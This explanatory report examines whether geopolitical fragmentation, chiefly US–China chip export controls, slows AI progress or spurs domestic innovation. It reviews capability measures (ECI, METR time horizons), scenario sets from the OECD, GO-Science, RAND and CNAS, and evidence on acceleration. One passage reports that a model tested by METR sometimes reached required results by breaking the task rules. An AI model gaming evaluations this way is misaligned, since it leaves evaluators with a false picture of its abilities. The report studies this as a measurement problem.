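# AI Stagnation or Acceleration in a Divided World: Whether Geopolitical Fragmentation Slows AI Progress or Spurs Domestic Innovation

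## The question, its terms and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on an international supply chain. American firms design most of the chips used to train AI models, factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and a Dutch company builds the lithography machines that the factories need. Since 2019 the United States has restricted China's access to more and more of this chain, and China has responded with restrictions of its own. Fragmentation here means the world splitting into blocs that restrict the flow of chips, computing power, models, researchers and ideas to one another. So far, governments have restricted these flows mainly through export controls, which ban the supply of listed goods, technology or services to certain countries or firms, or require a license for it.

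Analysts disagree about what happens to a country that loses access to foreign chips and models. Some expect delay. FDD (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says the US controls are meant to slow China's progress and argues that a shortage of computing power now limits Chinese developers. Others expect the country to develop its own substitutes. ITIF (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that shutting US firms out of foreign markets gives Chinese companies more customers and a stronger incentive to replace American suppliers. Economists call this response induced innovation, meaning research undertaken because an input has become scarce or expensive.

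The two claims could both be true, because FDD's is about China's AI models and ITIF's is about its chip industry. Chinese models could well fall further behind while Chinese chipmakers grow faster than they otherwise would have. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* assesses the controls' effects separately on China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models and its share of the AI infrastructure market.

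### Three outcomes

The wider question can be separated in a similar way. The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time, and a follower is a country or developer whose best models are behind it. Fragmentation can change the speed of progress at the world frontier, the speed of progress in the country that loses access, and the direction of that country's research, meaning which problems its researchers choose to work on. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it, and it depends on both speeds.

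An example with invented numbers shows how these can diverge. Suppose the frontier of AI capability rises 14 points a year on some scale, and a follower improves at the same rate but is 7 points, or six months, behind. The leading country then stops selling it chips. The follower slows to 10 points a year, while the frontier speeds up to 15 because the leader's own developers buy the chips that would have gone abroad. After a year the follower is 12 points behind, and its lag is almost ten months. Meanwhile, its researchers have turned from training larger models to getting more out of each chip, and its chipmakers have gained new customers. The policy looks like a success if judged only by the lag, but it has also helped the follower's chip industry.

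Suppose instead that the split hurts the leader more, because its chip firms lose revenue that paid for research. The frontier slows to 10 points a year and the follower to 11. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 6, but the lag grows from six months to about seven because each point now takes the frontier longer. Both sides progress more slowly, and whether the follower is catching up depends on whether the gap is measured in points or months.

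US policy is mostly about the lag. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own. Measuring direction requires other evidence. For example, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, used titles and abstracts to identify AI papers about doing more with less computing power, and tracked the difference between Chinese and American counts each quarter. A rise in such papers would show where effort went, but not whether Chinese AI as a whole improved faster.

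### What goes into AI progress

Developers make better models by combining computing power, better methods, data, researchers and money. The field's word for computing power, when it trains or runs AI models, is compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises when researchers find better model designs or training methods. Forecasters often combine the two into effective compute:

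effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so a developer with half the chips and twice the efficiency of its rival has the same effective compute. If physical compute and efficiency both triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If restrictions then limit the growth of physical compute to a doubling, efficiency has to grow 4.5-fold to produce the same ninefold growth. This arithmetic doesn't show whether researchers short of chips can find the extra efficiency, since they also need compute for their experiments.

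The other inputs work partly through these two. Money pays for chips and researchers, researchers raise efficiency, and models learn from data. Governments have concentrated on compute because it is the easiest input to withhold. China does well on data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, but advanced chips are scarce and few companies supply them. In the last quarter of 2025, US firms accounted for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Nvidia alone accounting for 67%, while China's Huawei had a small but growing share.

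### How to measure capability

Any claim that restrictions slow or speed AI progress needs a measure of how capable the models are. A single benchmark, the field's standard kind of test, is a poor measure because models soon reach the maximum score. After that, the benchmark can't measure further progress, which may be as fast as ever. A plateau is a lasting fall in the growth of AI capability to near zero. Distinguishing a plateau from a maximum score on a benchmark requires a scale that can still measure progress after models reach the top score on any one test.

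The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges the results of many benchmarks into such a scale; Epoch AI's *Overview* gives their number as 41. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the index estimates a capability *C* for each model *m*, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark *b*, so as to fit the observed scores to the curve

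$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. On a steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 more capability points to go from 20% to 80%, while on the shallower WeirdML it needs about 35. Because the sets of tests run on different models overlap, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they share no test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It stood at 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November.

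The ECI's obvious weakness is that it reduces capability, which has more than one dimension, to a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that no single number can capture capability cleanly. Their fit underestimated one Anthropic model's score on a coding test and overestimated the scores of several Anthropic models on a test with images. A highly specialised model can be excellent in its domain and still have a low ECI. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. China's leading developers release many of their models as open-weight, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify the models. The ECI may therefore make China's lag look somewhat shorter than it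 is.

The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, has a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 50% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would, and its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a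 third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A main contributor to the original time-horizon paper has since explained how people read too much into the number. The estimates are rough. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. They also depend on the kind of work, and horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Real jobs are messier than the tests because they involve unclear goals, other people and years of background knowledge. Long horizons are also hard to measure, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure those above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a newer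 and harder set of tasks to estimate horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is only partly reassuring, because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark and could miss the same abilities. The ECI is more useful for comparing countries because Epoch AI scores dozens of Chinese models, while METR has published horizons for only a handful.

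### What governments can cut off

Fragmentation affects AI progress most directly through chip sales. A ban reduces the number of chips a country can add, but not the number it already owns. Controls on chipmaking equipment act more slowly, by limiting the country's ability to make its own chips later. These controls require cooperation among allies because firms in the United States, Europe and Japan together add 89% of the value in the equipment industry, according to the American Action Forum. Developers can get around both kinds of restriction by renting compute abroad. A developer in China, for example, can use chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China.

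Access to more capable foreign models matters because a developer can train its own model on their answers, a technique called distillation, and so gain capability it did not pay to develop. This is one kind of spillover, in which developers or countries use knowledge that others produced. Open-weight models spread such knowledge even more freely, and their developers cannot withdraw them after release. Research collaboration is the oldest channel, and it includes joint papers, conferences, study abroad and engineers changing employers. Governments can obstruct it with visa rules and limits on joint work, but anyone can still read published papers.

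The main measures so far, with China's replies:

- 16 May 2019: The United States put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may send controlled items only under licence.
- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support.
- 21 May 2023: China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the products of Micron, an American maker of memory chips.
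- 1 August 2023: China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers use.
- 17 October 2023: The United States widened its chip controls to cover models that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits.
- 2 December 2024: The United States added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and further chipmaking equipment; a day later China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
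- 13 January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that it presented in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025); the rule also covered advanced models with unpublished parameters, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025).
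- April 2025: China required export licences for seven rare earths, in reply to US tariffs, and the United States required them for the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Washington relented on the H20 in July.
- 12 May 2025: The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of the Diffusion rule, as *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* records.
- September 2025: China's internet regulator told large technology firms to stop buying one of Nvidia's China-specific chips, the Financial Times reported.
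- 29 September 2025: The United States extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China widened its rare-earth controls on 9 October, and in November the two governments suspended both steps for a year.
- January 2026: The United States began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Its most advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, were still not to go there, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute.
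- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare (October 2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.
- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access to advanced chips, which BIS (2026) had announced four days earlier, took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

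Washington loosened its controls several times, and often several things changed at once. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips and chipmaking equipment on the same day, and less than eight weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed what AI developers everywhere were trying to build. A simple comparison of Chinese AI before and after that autumn combines the effects of all these changes.

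## How published scenarios treat the pace of AI and the division between countries

Several governments and research organisations have published scenarios of how AI could develop by 2030 or later. They had to decide how fast AI might improve, how far countries might cut one another off, and whether one affects the other.

A scenario describes one way that the future could go, without giving a probability. A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome, for example a 20% chance that AI reaches a plateau before 2030, and anyone can later compare a series of forecasts with events. A scenario has to be plausible and consistent, so that officials can ask whether their plans would still work if it came true. Scenarios are useful for preparing for the unexpected, but they mislead readers who treat them as forecasts. If two out of five scenarios have slow progress, that isn't an estimate that slow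 progress is 40% likely.

### Building a set of scenarios

Authors usually begin with critical uncertainties, the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. They choose possible outcomes for each, combine them, and discard the combinations that make no sense. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), explains the procedure. For the first version, in 2023, GO-Science drew on more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other, which cut the list to 13, and the experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update separates the effect on jobs from adoption, making six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5.

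Authors' beliefs about cause and effect influence which combinations of AI pace and division they discard. A team that believes AI cannot improve quickly in a world that fights over chips will discard that combination, so readers will see a divided world only with slow progress. A team that keeps both fast and slow progress in a divided world treats pace and division as largely independent. Either way, the scenarios show what the team and its experts believe and are not evidence that fragmentation slows AI or speeds it up. The reasons authors give for a link are more useful because readers can check them.

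### The OECD's four trajectories

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. It describes four ways AI might advance or slow down by 2030, using information available up to October 2025. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research, interviewed nine specialists in AI and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and extrapolated existing trends.

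If progress stalls, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They know a great deal and can do short, clearly specified tasks, but they need detailed prompts, still make things up and lose track during longer tasks. If progress slows, AI systems become useful assistants that finish well-specified tasks lasting hours or days, while people supply the context and review important decisions. If progress continues, they do many purely digital professional tasks lasting about a month, and people mainly set the goals and limits. If progress accelerates, they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work, revise their own strategies and learn on the job, although robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

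Hobbs and colleagues also rate AI on nine five-point scales for abilities such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, where 5 means human level. In late 2024 the OECD rated the best systems at 2 or 3 on all nine. The ratings stay at 2 or 3 if progress stalls, and seven of the nine reach 5 if it accelerates.

The extrapolations give these descriptions some numbers. They start from METR's time horizons and apply a different growth rule to each trajectory.

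| Trajectory | Growth rule | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Computer use in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Stops at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | 3 minutes | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Doubles at the 2025 rate | 24 days | Over a month | Moore's law for computer chips |
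| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over a month | Falling cost of DNA sequencing |

For software, the starting length is 137 minutes and the starting doubling time, *d*, is seven months. If each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, the time needed for *n* doublings is

$$T_n = d\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1})$$

with *r* = 1.3 if progress slows, 1 if it continues and 0.9 if it accelerates. Four doublings then take 43 months if progress slows, 28 if it continues and 24 if it accelerates. The accelerating rule soon becomes extreme. With *r* = 0.9, any number of doublings fits into 70 months, so the task length would become infinite in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month, beyond which they think the measure breaks down, and they admit that the 10% is fairly arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the accelerating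 scenario would arrive in 2027, and if it came only 3% faster, in 2034.

Each day in the table also represents 24 hours of work. The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends, whereas METR measures time spent working. The 24 days of software work are therefore 576 hours, or more than three months in a full-time job.

The specialists expected AI in 2030 to have abilities that fit the slowing and continuing trajectories. All thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four trajectories and decline to assign probabilities.

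The paper gives the division between countries one sentence. Fragmentation could limit access to computing power, data and skilled people, or it could trigger large national investments. The paper treats both the direction and the size of the effect as uncertain. The four trajectories don't develop the point, although each allows for government policy that speeds or slows AI, deliberately or not. Fragmentation is therefore a possible cause of faster or slower progress in these scenarios, but the paper only names the ways it might have that effect.

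### What has happened since October 2025

The OECD paper's stall scenario already looks wrong for software. In that scenario, the best systems of 2030 can complete tasks of about four hours. GO-Science reports METR's estimate for February 2026 as 12 hours, and on METR's newer, harder tasks the best public models of November 2026 reach up to 27 hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen.

The slowing trajectory also looks doubtful. Counting from October 2025, the formula reaches 27 hours in autumn 2028 if progress slows, in late 2027 if it continues and in summer 2027 if it accelerates. AI is therefore ahead of all four curves in software. The comparison is rough, because the newer tasks differ from those behind the 137-minute figure and the estimates have wide margins of error. But the latest figure would be consistent with the stall only if it were about six times too high. Being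 ahead of the accelerating curve doesn't prove that progress is accelerating, since a steady trend with a shorter doubling time would also put AI ahead of it.

Other abilities are harder to judge. The time that a car could drive itself without human intervention was doubling only about every 20 months. Even if that trend had continued, the time would not yet have doubled, so it is too early to tell whether progress in driving has stalled.

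If AI progress levelled off now, it would do so as in the OECD's stall scenario, but at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this when they mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. The causes they list for a stall, including limits to current methods and a sharp fall in investment, could all still occur, but their picture of 2030, with systems much like those of 2025, would still be wrong. Their rule for the stall lets task length double once more before growth stops. From 27 hours, that gives 54, slightly more than the two days they project for 2030 if progress slows. A government preparing for a plateau should therefore assume roughly the software abilities of the slowing trajectory, and it can no longer use the stall as its minimum.

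### When conflict slows AI

GO-Science published its update four months after the OECD paper and included no scenario in which AI progress stalls. Even the update's lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026, and in both of its slow-progress scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. The OECD and GO-Science scenarios describe similar levels of capability, but they aren't fully independent, because Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the GO-Science update.

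Global cooperation is one of GO-Science's six uncertainties. At the bottom of the scale, rivalry causes fragmentation and conflict and disrupts AI supply chains. At the top, countries still compete, but they agree on shared standards and supply chains are fairly stable. Cooperation and the pace of AI progress vary fairly independently across the five scenarios. AI comes to handle most of a remote worker's tasks in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but Augmented Growth has the highest score for cooperation and Transformation Economy the lowest. Progress is fastest in Take-Off, which involves an arms race. GO-Science attributes the speed mainly to AI systems that automate AI research, not to the race. The race leads governments and companies to neglect safety and adopt AI sooner.

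Open Frontier is the only scenario in which the division between countries clearly slows AI. The world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres, and export controls and conflict in East Asia limit the supply of computing power. Progress at the frontier slows after 2028. Businesses can't get enough computing power for the most advanced closed models, so they turn to open-weight models that need less. The gap between open and closed models narrows, companies from more countries compete at the frontier, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe.

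GO-Science partly argues that division between countries could slow AI progress by disrupting the supply of chips. It notes that Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, that much of AI's recent progress may be due to growth in compute, and that progress may slow if that growth does. It doesn't estimate how large a disruption would be needed or how much it would hold back AI capabilities. Its summary of how the uncertainties affect one another leaves out this link, and suggests instead that low cooperation could lead to a race, which might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. The summary adds that more capable AI could set off an arms race and more fragmentation, or perhaps prompt countries to cooperate.

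Open Frontier also says little about the effect of export controls on their own, because its scenario combines them with a conflict that interrupts chip production in Taiwan. Such a conflict takes chips away from everyone, including the leading American developers, while a ban on sales to China takes them only from China and may leave more for American developers. The scenario therefore can't show whether a country that loses access to chips would fall further behind while the leader kept advancing.

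Slow Burn, GO-Science's other scenario with slow progress, attributes the slowdown to a shortage of compute, limits to current model designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. China gains here as well, because competition shifts to price and large-scale deployment, where its energy supply and manufacturing capacity are advantages. Europe gains ground in the plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. That scenario is one of five that combine the pace of AI with how concentrated its development is. In these scenarios, the slowdown changes the balance between countries, whatever its cause. This is plausible, because a country that keeps improving will eventually catch up with leaders that have stopped.

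Slower progress at the frontier doesn't guarantee a shorter lag. GO-Science points out that open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones even during rapid progress, and puts the lag at about three months. In Transformation Economy, the lag is around 18 months because only two American companies can afford the largest training runs. The lag depends largely on how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some people expect rivals to imitate quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive.

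### Scenarios that assume very capable AI

Other authors focus mainly on power between states and assume rapid progress. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and will transform the world. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that people can. They chose scenarios for the size of their consequences, even if they were unlikely, and tested and revised them through 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts.

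RAND's eight scenarios combine two variables. AGI development is either centralised or spread among several actors, and it either strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both or halts. When several actors develop AGI, the four outcomes are a leading coalition of democracies, a second Cold War, a "wild frontier" in which both sides lose power, and a halt called "the corked bottle". When development is centralised, the outcomes are American dominance as in the 1990s, a Chinese advantage, an "AGI coup" that weakens both sides, and a halt called "Mushroom Cloud Computing".

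Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation a crucial determinant of the geopolitical outcome, so their scenarios treat division between countries mostly as a result of how AGI arrives. The pace of AI isn't an axis, and it changes only in the two scenarios where development halts. The scenarios are little help in judging whether chip controls slow anyone down. Others could still borrow one part of RAND's method, which is to identify the assumptions behind each future and look for signposts that would show them failing.

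*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, starts from the rivalry between the United States and China. It divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. Its premise is that AGI is imminent or already exists, and it offers no forecast of whether or when AGI will come. It covers how AGI could change the balance of power, for example through economic growth, new weapons or loss of control over the systems. According to the paper, the phases could blur together if nobody can observe exactly when AGI arrives.

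CNAS treats the split between the United States and China as a premise, and the race towards AGI could deepen it by raising the risk of military conflict. CNAS recommends that Washington keep American resources and technology from helping China develop AI. Whether that would delay China is an empirical question, which the CNAS phases can't answer because they are defined by who already has AGI.

### Fragmentation as cause, result or separate axis

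| Scenario set | What varies | Pace of AI | Role of fragmentation | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Speed of progress to 2030 | The main axis, from stall to acceleration | Possible cause, in either direction | Channels named, effect not estimated |
| GO-Science | Six uncertainties, including capability and cooperation | One axis, without a stall | Mostly a separate axis; a cause in Open Frontier; a result when capable AI sets off an arms race | Partly argued, through the supply of compute |
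| Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | Centralisation of AGI development and who gains from it | Assumed, except where development halts | Mostly a result of how AGI arrives | Effect of AGI on power argued; arrival of AGI assumed |
| CNAS | Which of two rivals has AGI | Assumed | Premise, which the race could reinforce | Effect of AGI on rivalry argued; arrival of AGI assumed |

The scenario sets that assume AGI can't be used to show how fragmentation affects the pace of AI, because they fix that pace in advance. The OECD and GO-Science leave it open. The OECD paper describes how fragmentation could slow AI or speed it up, and doesn't favour either effect. In one GO-Science scenario, fragmentation slows AI by restricting compute, and GO-Science mentions only briefly that a race could speed up dangerous capabilities. Neither set includes a future in which a country loses access to foreign chips and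 then advances faster because of it. This possibility may have seemed implausible, or nobody may have considered it. Its absence is only weak evidence against induced innovation, particularly since GO-Science chose its original five scenarios partly by a vote on which were the most varied and informative.

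## Whether AI capability growth is levelling off or speeding up

AI models are still improving quickly, and on the two main measures of capability they are improving faster than they were in 2023. It is much harder to say whether this will last, because growth heading for a ceiling looks almost the same as growth without one until the ceiling is fairly close. The plateaus predicted since 2024 have not arrived.

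### How fast capability has grown

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The record rose from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174. A straight line through those earlier records reaches about 168 on that date, which puts the model about five months ahead of the trend.

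Steady gains on the ECI correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, because ECI points track the horizon's logarithm. METR estimated the horizon at about an hour in March 2025. It had found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, a rate many forecasts relied on. At that rate, the best models would now have a horizon of about seven hours, but Kinniment and colleagues estimate up to 27 hours and a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. The pace had already picked up before 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

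The growth rate is better established than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's task times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

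Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes reached the required result by breaking the rules. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so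 some of the growth over the next two years was easier than it looked. This can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already above 30 minutes.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more formally. It fits eight curves to the earlier data from each of four measures and checks how well each curve predicts the next six months of scores. The ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks all showed acceleration. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

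The test has two limits. The three records that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Also, none of the eight curves tested was S-shaped, and the slowest of the smooth ones was a straight line, so the researchers could distinguish steady growth from faster growth but were unlikely to detect growth that was starting to level off.

### Benchmarks that run out

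The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of maths problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the later score on a revised version of the benchmark. Most of the rise came in the first half of 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of less than 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 early in the year, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5.

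A chart of Tier 4 scores will be almost flat from now on, however fast AI improves. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 169, and two months later the record was 174, but Tier 4 scores could hardly reflect that gain because they had only 2.4 percentage points left to rise. In the ECI's formula, steadily rising capability produces an S-shaped curve on every benchmark, so scores rise fastest around 50% and flatten near the top even when progress is steady.

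### Why a curve gives little warning

Real plateaus often have an S-shape too. The standard model is logistic growth, in which a quantity *y* grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling *K*:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right)$$

Dividing both sides by *y* gives the proportional growth rate, *r*(1 − *y*/*K*). When *y* is far below the ceiling *K*, this rate is close to *r*, the rate of exponential growth. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 90% of *r*, and at half the ceiling it is 50%.

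Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon has a ceiling of 270 hours, ten times the latest figure of 27 hours, and that it doubled every four months when it was far below that ceiling. The table compares this curve with an exponential that also starts at 27 hours but keeps doubling every four months.

| Months from now | Logistic growth | Exponential growth | Current doubling time on the logistic curve |
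|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 4.4 months |
| 6.3 | 68 hours | 81 hours | 5.3 months |
| 12.7 | 135 hours | 243 hours | 8 months |
| 25.4 | 243 hours | 2,187 hours | 40 months |

After six months, the exponential curve is only 20% higher than the one with a ceiling. That gap is too small to detect with measurements like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours even when METR counted all cheating as failure. The difference becomes clear after about a year, when the time horizon is already halfway to the ceiling.

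The same arithmetic makes it unlikely that the ceiling is very close. At half the ceiling, the doubling time should be twice what it was at the start, but METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen. No slowdown has appeared in the data, although a new technique could hide one for a while by raising *r*.

METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its data because, with only the early part of the curve to go on, tiny differences in the measurements produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one anyway in February, using METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Its inflection point, after which each month adds less than the one before, was 6 June 2025.

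The better fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fits its exponential to their logarithms. They admit that the comparison isn't fair, and squared errors in the horizons depend mostly on the few most recent models. Their curve also implied a ceiling of at most about five hours, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's estimate for February 2026, the month the paper came out, was 12 hours.

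Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, evenly spaced in time, keeps growing until the last of them levels off. Apparently exponential growth may therefore come from a series of inventions, each with limited gains, and last only as long as new ones arrive. Their fit puts the inflection point at November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast falls below METR's exponential from July 2026.

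The model from Ge and colleagues is also failing so far. The ECI record rose by nearly 12 points in the five months after Fable 5's release in June, compared with 7 in the six months before. Five months is a short test, though, and they presented the model as a plausible alternative for others to check against new data, not as a firm forecast.

### How earlier predictions have fared

In November 2024, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. AI as a whole kept improving, with the ECI record rising from about 137 then to 174 now, although many commentators had taken the Reuters story and similar reports to mean that progress had stalled. Sutskever's narrower claim has some support, since models without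 reasoning were improving less than half as fast as the frontier did afterwards. Even so, they were still improving, and GPT-4.5 set a new high for them in February 2025.

Doubts returned after GPT-5, which disappointed many users. In August 2025 Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" The ECI record has risen 24 points since GPT-5, more than it rose in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, excluding reasoning models.

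Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other subjects, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI tests, superforecasters gave the eventual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%.

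Survey forecasts about the more distant future can't be checked yet, but they have changed considerably from one survey to the next. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, who put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

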